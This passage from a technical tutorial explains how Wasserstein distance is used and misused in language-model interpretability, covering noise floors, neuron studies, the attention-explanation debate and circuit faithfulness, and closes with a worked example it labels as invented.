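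They also prove that estimates from a limited sample will still pick the right match if every estimated distance is within $e$ of its true value and the best match is closer than the second best by more than $2e$.

### Estimating W1 from samples

A softmax gives every probability in an attention row or next-token distribution, so comparing two such distributions involves no sampling error. Sampling error arises when the experimenter sees only some of the values, such as a neuron's outputs on a particular set of texts or a sample of a model's answers.

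**Two samples from the same distribution almost always have a positive W1.** For two samples of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution (with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the expected W1 is about $1.82/\sqrt{n}$:

| Draws in each sample | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected W1 (true value 0) | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

The noise floor is the W1 expected between two samples from the same distribution, so a measured W1 of 0.15 between two samples of 100 draws is no evidence of a difference. To use total variation distance (TV) on continuous data, the experimenter must first bin the values, because values from separate samples rarely match exactly.

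In one dimension, quadrupling the number of draws halves the noise floor. In $d \ge 3$ dimensions, the worst-case error falls only as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of draws, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many draws. In ten dimensions, that is 1,024 times as many.

In thousands of dimensions, the noise floor can hide large differences between distributions. Suppose two samples of 100 points each come from the same distribution, a standard normal in each of 4,000 independent dimensions. The true W1 is 0, but nearly every pair of points is about $\sqrt{8000} \approx 89$ apart, so any plan that matches the samples moves points nearly that far on average. If one distribution then shifts by 10, the true W1 becomes 10, but the typical distance rises only to $\sqrt{8100} = 90$, so the measured value rises by less than 1. Real hidden states vary mainly along far fewer directions, which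 makes the problem less severe but doesn't eliminate it.

The simplest way to measure the noise floor is to split one sample in half at random and compute W1 between the halves. For one-dimensional outputs, the result is about 1.4 times the noise floor of the original comparison, because each half has half as many draws.

A permutation test goes further and gives the probability of seeing so large a distance by chance:

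1. Compute W1 between the two samples.
2. Pool the samples, shuffle them, and divide them into two new groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute W1 between the new groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 999 times.
5. The p-value is the share of all 1,000 values, including the original, that are at least as large as the original.

W1 between the samples {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} is 3. There are 20 ways to divide the six numbers into two labelled groups of three, and only the original split and the same split with the labels swapped reach 3, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. This is the smallest p-value possible with samples of this size.

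The shuffling assumes that the draws are independent. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so an experimenter who has drawn many values from each text should shuffle whole texts. The test also requires about a thousand W1 calculations, which are quick in one dimension but slow in many.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, use a related test to find out which words in a prompt matter. They replace a word with a similar one, sample many answers to both prompts, and convert the answers to embeddings. They check whether answers to different prompts differ more than answers to the same prompt. They use the energy distance for this, partly because it works directly from pairwise comparisons and scales well with the number of samples. Its sampling error also falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any number of dimensions, which makes it a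 better choice than W1 for high-dimensional samples.

Sampling also causes a problem when W1 is a training target, because gradients estimated from samples are biased. That is why the model in the example from Bellemare and colleagues learned to predict a 0% chance for an event that has a 30% chance. With one observation at a time, the average gradient pushes the predicted probability down even when it is already too low. Batches of five observations reduce the bias, but still lead to a prediction of 20%. This bias matters for any explanation that researchers fit by minimizing W1 against small samples.

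### Neuron outputs, on a line

Each output of a single neuron is a number, so W1 takes little compute and its noise floor is low. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, used W1 to find unusual neurons in Pythia-1.4B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They ran Wikipedia text through each model and recorded the outputs of every neuron in the linear layers of the MLPs. They rescaled each neuron's outputs to mean 0 and variance 1, then used the Python library SciPy to compute W1 between these outputs and the standard normal distribution. The rescaling makes the score depend only on the shape of the distribution.

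Most neurons had roughly normal outputs, but every MLP had a few that did not. Sawmya and colleagues call these "Wasserstein neurons". In Llama-2-7B, they show a typical neuron with a W1 of 0.050 from a normal distribution and an unusual one with 0.524. A neuron that outputs only −1 and 1, equally often, would have a W1 of 0.535. Sampling error can't explain the difference between the two neurons, because only one of the distributions in each comparison is a sample, and the noise floor for 10,000 independent outputs is therefore about 0.013.

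They argue that these neurons separate similar inputs. To test this, they took pairs of inputs and divided the normalized difference in a neuron's output by the normalized difference in its input. The average ratio correlated strongly with W1.

They then removed most of the weights from the 3% of neurons with the highest W1 in Llama-3-8B. This worsened the model's predictions much more than doing the same to random neurons, and more than doing so to neurons with the largest weights or the highest output mean or variance. When they removed at least 95% of the weights, performance on general and mathematical reasoning collapsed, which did not happen with random neurons. Part of the difference may come from the pruning method, which removed more weights from high-W1 neurons than from others because the high-W1 neurons' weights were slightly smaller.

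Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) followed this up with a narrower ablation in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they took the 1% of neurons with the highest W1 in each MLP and set their negative outputs to zero. To raise perplexity as much with the lowest-W1 neurons, they had to change 20% to 50% of all neurons, depending on the model.

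Ablating Wasserstein neurons caused large drops on tests of grammar, but ablating low-W1 neurons did not. On eight other benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B, ablating Wasserstein neurons raised the error rate by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for low-W1 neurons.

W1 worked well here for finding neurons to study, but it doesn't show what is unusual about them. A neuron that gives the same output except for very rare extreme values could score close to 0.8 without usefully separating similar inputs. W1 may not be essential either, since Kong and colleagues got the same qualitative result when they selected neurons by the ratio of output to input differences.

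### Hidden states, in thousands of dimensions

Chen and colleagues applied W1 to hidden states to find where a model's reasoning goes wrong. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each maths problem eight times and divided every attempt into overlapping spans of 100 tokens, starting 25 tokens apart. Each span gives a sample of 100 hidden states from the last layer. A span's score is its smallest Sinkhorn distance to any span from an attempt with the opposite result (right or wrong).

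Each comparison needs only 10,000 distances because the spans are short, but there are many comparisons. Four successful and four failed attempts of 3,000 tokens each produce about 219,000 pairs of spans for one problem.

To check the scores, they had the model restart from many points in each attempt and complete the answer 16 times. As the attempts went on, the share of correct completions fell and the distance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96. Most of this reflects position, because both quantities change steadily along an attempt. Among spans at similar positions, the correlation was between −0.055 and −0.225. Where the success rate changed from one point to the next, its change had a correlation of −0.42 with the change in distance. The distance therefore seems to contain some information about errors, but much less than a correlation of −0.96 would indicate.

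The noise floor is a serious concern with 100 points in 3,584 dimensions. The average distance was about 0.67 in the first quarter of positions and 0.75 in the last, so it was already high where right and wrong attempts should differ least. Chen and colleagues prove that spans after an error have larger expected distances than spans before it, provided the true difference is more than twice the noise floor. They assume that the noise floor for $n$ tokens in $d$ dimensions is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. This factor is 0.999 for a span of 100 tokens, so longer spans would hardly lower the noise floor. They also assume that hidden states are independent, but those of neighbouring tokens are not.

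They report that completion rates distinguish spans from right and wrong attempts better as the distance grows, with the AUROC rising from about 0.65 to over 0.97. They offer this as evidence that the signal exceeds the noise. Measuring the distance between spans from two successful attempts would be a more direct check.

Smoothing adds another error. The paper uses the uncorrected Sinkhorn score, which has a bias of up to 20.8, and calls this bias negligible. It also divides all distances by the average length of a hidden state. If the figures of 0.67 and 0.75 were calculated after this division, the gap between them is larger than the maximum bias only if the average length is over 260. The bias probably affects most pairs of spans similarly, in which case the ranking could stay the same.

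Chen and colleagues then used the distances in reinforcement learning, where the standard method gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame. Giving more weight to tokens in high-distance spans raised the average score on five maths benchmarks by 1.5 or 1.6 points for each of three models. Training took 7.4% to 15.5% longer, with the smallest increase for the largest model.

They also repeated the training with other measures in place of W1. The cosine distance between the average hidden states of two spans reached a peak accuracy of 48.4%, slightly below the standard method's 48.8%. The Chamfer distance, which is based on how far each point is from its nearest neighbour in the other span, and the kernel-based MMD both beat the standard method. W1 had the highest peak by a small margin. The comparison supports using the whole distribution of hidden states instead of its average,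 but it gives little reason to prefer W1 to MMD. MMD needs no transport plan, and its sampling error, like that of the energy distance, falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any number of dimensions.

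## What does a small distance show about an explanation?

A small distance shows that two distributions are close, but it doesn't show that the explanation behind one of them is right, because a wrong explanation can produce almost the same distribution. If a model estimates people's ages from the birth years in their biographies, the explanation that it recognizes their names could still match its predictions on every biography a researcher tries.

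### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the then-common practice of explaining a model's answer by pointing to the words with the highest attention weights. Most of their models were BiLSTMs, a type of network widespread before transformers. A BiLSTM reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. An attention layer averages these vectors, and the model predicts from the average. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diabetes in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

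For each text, "Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) kept the word vectors fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left the prediction almost unchanged. It measured the difference in attention by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which cannot exceed 0.69, and the difference in predictions by total variation distance, which it limited to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the model's own weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

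It is easy to see how this can happen when there are only two possible answers. The prediction then depends on a weighted average of one number per word:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i z_i\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the attention on word $i$, $z_i$ is how strongly that word's vector favours a positive answer, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Suppose three words have $z$ values of 4, 2 and 0. Putting all the attention on the middle word gives a total of 2, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. The JSD between these attention patterns is 0.69, and the TV between the predictions is 0. When predictions are confident, even different totals can give nearly the same probability. Raising the total from 5 to 8 changes it by only 0.006.

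A trivial change may also produce a large JSD, because JSD doesn't measure how far the attention moved. A BiLSTM's vectors for neighbouring words probably contain much of the same information, so moving attention to the next word may make little difference.

Jain and Wallace also checked whether attention agreed with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word. The average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47 for BiLSTMs, depending on the dataset and class. It was between 0.48 and 0.84 for simpler models that process each word separately. They suggest that the correlation is lower for BiLSTMs because each of their vectors can carry information from the whole text.

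### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not the search for alternative weights. Their main objection, "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", is that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also point out that Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the changed weights.

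They therefore trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending differently. On four datasets, these models were about as accurate as the originals, and their attention had an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51 from the original attention. Models trained only to match the predictions had a JSD of 0.04 to 0.10. So a working model could attend very differently from the original, though not as differently as the search on individual texts had suggested.

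They next tested whether the weights would help a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with 1 being perfect. SST and IMDb are collections of film reviews.

| Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
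| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat the alternative ones on three of the four datasets, which suggests that the original weights contain information about which words matter. However, the alternative weights in this test came from more extreme models, with a JSD of about 0.58 to 0.65, so the test doesn't show how well weights from less extreme models would have done.

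Wiegreffe and Pinter also added two baselines that the original study lacked. First, they trained models whose attention was always uniform. On two news datasets, these were almost as accurate as the normal models (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so they dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Second, they retrained the normal model from eight random starting points. For hospital notes of patients without diabetes, changing the starting point alone changed the attention a lot, so a large JSD on those notes is less surprising.

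Both papers used JSD for attention and TV for predictions. They differed on which alternatives count and whether an explanation has to be unique, not on the choice of distance. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

The dispute continued without a clear winner. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to know which input words mattered should use methods designed to measure that, such as gradients. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, describes the debate as unlikely to end soon.

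### Faithful circuits can still mislead

Research on circuits has the same problem. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks and looked for a single circuit. One task was addition, and the other was recalling which object was in which box. They scored faithfulness by the logit difference, on the scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the full model. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with circuits containing 5% of the model's connections:

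| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, but these scores don't show that the model uses one mechanism for both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, and 28% with both. The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair with the main discovery method, and for seven of nine with a cruder one.

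Very different circuits can also have the same score on a single task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven variants of a standard method. On a task about choosing a later year, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs. Yet one of those six had 10 connections, another had 28, and the two shared only three.

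They also found that small changes in the data altered the circuit. When they resampled the input texts and repeated the search 100 times, the average overlap between two circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either) was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. One cause is that a connection's importance varies between inputs. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect on the Mary-and-John task was often about half its mean, even when they calculated the effect exactly. With the usual fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

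Some of this instability may come from poor circuits rather than several good ones. In the same Llama model, most of the circuits for the Mary-and-John task disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, so their disagreement with each other matters little.

### The score depends on how the experiment is run

Faithfulness scores can change a lot even when the circuit and the distance stay the same. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested the best-known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. The original study had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. That figure came from mean-ablating the attention heads outside the circuit, and other reasonable choices changed it:

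| Change to the experiment | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of the mean | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token, not just where the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the mean | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

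The last change is only arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 80%, while averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 75% and 300%, gives 188%.

The circuit was also much less faithful on individual prompts than on average. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

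Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. In one tiny transformer built to run a known program, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so the correct circuit has to include it. If the connection is instead given its value from another input, nothing changes, and the correct circuit can leave it out. When they used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three search methods all found it perfectly.

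Rai and colleagues provide a way to tell whether a difference between two scores is larger than chance would produce. They drew two random samples of the same size, with replacement, from 200 test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and recorded the gap. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the gaps as the noise floor. Across 49 combinations of model and task variant, the median floor was 5.6 percentage points, and the range was 1.3 to 21.9.

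One further case, with a floor of about 122 points, was left out. The full model and the empty circuit had almost the same logit difference, so the score's denominator was close to zero. If the denominator is 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the circuit's logit difference changes the score by 100 points.

This noise floor accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts. A new search might find a different circuit, as Méloux and colleagues observed, and a different ablation might change the score.

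### What the earth mover's distance rewards

The most detailed comparison of the earth mover's distance with other scores comes from research on human vision. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, examined eight ways to score saliency maps, which predict where people will look in a picture. The correct answers came from tracking the eyes of 39 people as they looked at 300 photographs. Simple baselines show what each score rewards:

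| Prediction | Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's gaze | 3.48 | 6.19 | 0.53 |
| The centre of every picture | 3.72 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| The gaze map of another picture | 4.59 | 6.12 | 0.20 |
| Equal probability everywhere | 6.35 | 2.09 | 0.00 |

By earth mover's distance, a gaze map from the wrong picture is 28% closer to the true map than a uniform map is, because people tend to look near the centre of any picture. By KL divergence, the wrong picture's map is far worse than the uniform one, since it gives almost no probability to some of the places where people looked. A program that predicts a model's attention can lower its earth mover's distance in a similar way by predicting the attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention on most inputs.

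The earth mover's distance was also the least sensitive to gaps in a prediction. Bylinskii and colleagues deleted a random half of the above-average pixels from the correct map. This moved the earth mover's distance only 3% of the way from a perfect score to the score of a uniform map, compared with 61% for the overlap between the maps (1 − TV). The earth mover's distance changed little because the gaps can be filled from nearby pixels. Similarly, if a head attends equally to ten consecutive tokens and a program predicts equal attention to every other one, TV is 0.5 but W1 is only half a token. This low W1 is misleading if the claim is about which tokens the head attends to.

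The earth mover's distance can also be smaller for a compromise that is never right than for an answer that is sometimes right. Suppose people look equally often at three objects, each 10 cm from the other two. Always predicting one of the objects gives a distance of 6.7 cm, while predicting the empty point in the middle gives 5.8 cm. TV is lower for the real object, at 0.67 against 1. On a line, a compromise between two equally likely answers gives the same distance as either answer. If a model is split evenly between 1950 and 1990, an explanation that predicts 1970 has a distance of 20 years, and so does one that predicts 1950.

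Despite these differences, the earth mover's distance ranked the saliency models much as four of the other scores did, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.98 within this group of five. Bylinskii and colleagues suggest that the models usually made completely wrong predictions rather than slightly misplaced ones, so measuring distance added little. They recommend two correlation-based scores for general use, partly because the earth mover's distance is slow to compute. They consider it useful when a prediction may be slightly out of place.

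Part of the disagreement between scores came from the maps themselves. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) converted several models' predictions into probabilities and used these to derive the best map for each score. The scores then agreed much more about which model was best, though not completely. The study did not include the earth mover's distance.

### Problems specific to reporting W1

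Unlike TV, W1 has no fixed upper bound, and for prices there may be no natural maximum. Its units also differ between tasks, which makes results hard to combine. Suppose explanation A has a W1 of 5 tokens on an attention task and 0.5 years on a question about dates, and explanation B has 1 token and 1 year on the same tasks. The averages are 2.75 for A and 1 for B, so B looks better. Measuring the dates in months changes the averages to 5.5 and 6.5, so A looks better.

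Dividing W1 by a baseline's score removes the units, but the baseline must be chosen carefully. Dividing by the score of uniform attention has the same drawback as dividing by the largest distance in the row. For a previous-token head, a program that is one token off then gets a normalized score of 0.27 at position 10 and 0.02 at position 100.

A shuffled baseline uses the head's attention on another text of the same length as the prediction. A previous-token head has the same pattern on every text, so the baseline's W1 is 0 and the normalized score is undefined. A baseline of 0 also shows that the program needs no information about the words. If only a few inputs have near-zero baselines, dividing the average W1 by the average baseline, instead of averaging a ratio for each input, keeps those inputs from dominating the result.

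Averages over inputs can also hide rare, large errors. An average W1 of 1.5 years could mean that every prediction is off by 1.5 years, or that most are nearly perfect and a few are off by decades.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher claims that a small circuit produces a model's estimates of people's ages by subtracting the birth year in a biography from the year the text was written. The numbers below are invented. The test set has 200 biographies, and the possible answers are whole ages from 0 to 99. The ground metric is the absolute difference in years. The researcher mean-ablates every connection outside the circuit and compares the resulting probabilities with the full model's.

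W1 is 0.5 years on 190 of the biographies and 20 years on the other ten, so the average is 1.5 years. How good this looks depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | W1 from the full model | Circuit's W1 as a share of this |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible distance | 99 years | 1.5% |
| Equal probability for every age | 27 years | 5.5% |
| The model's prediction for another biography | 12 years | 12% |
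| The best single age for all biographies | 8.5 years | 17% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they show how much of the score requires reading the biography. Most people in the test set are probably adults, so even a poor explanation would easily beat a uniform guess.

W1 for any single biography has no sampling error, but the average depends on the choice of biographies. Resampling them as Rai and colleagues did gives a noise floor of about 0.8 years, so a rival circuit with an average of 2 years is not clearly worse. Scoring both circuits on the same biographies in each resample would make the comparison more sensitive if their distances tend to be large on the same ones.

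The researcher should also report the median (0.5 years) and the average over the worst 5% (20 years). If all ten failures are biographies that mention two people, the full model may be using a mechanism that the circuit lacks to decide whose age to give. The researcher would not have suspected this from the average alone.

None of these figures tests whether the circuit reads the birth year. To test that, the researcher has to intervene on the full model. If the claim is right, replacing the activation said to carry a birth year of 1960 with one from a text where the year is 1970 should lower the estimated age by ten years. The researcher compares the resulting output with the model's own prediction when the biography is edited to give 1970 as the birth year.

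Before the swap, W1 from this target is 10 years. If it falls to 2 years after the swap, the activation accounts for most of the effect. As a control, swapping a random activation of the same size in the same layer should leave W1 close to 10. If swapping the chosen activation lowers W1 no more than the control does, the claim about the birth year is probably wrong, even though the circuit's predictions are still within 1.5 years of the model's on average.
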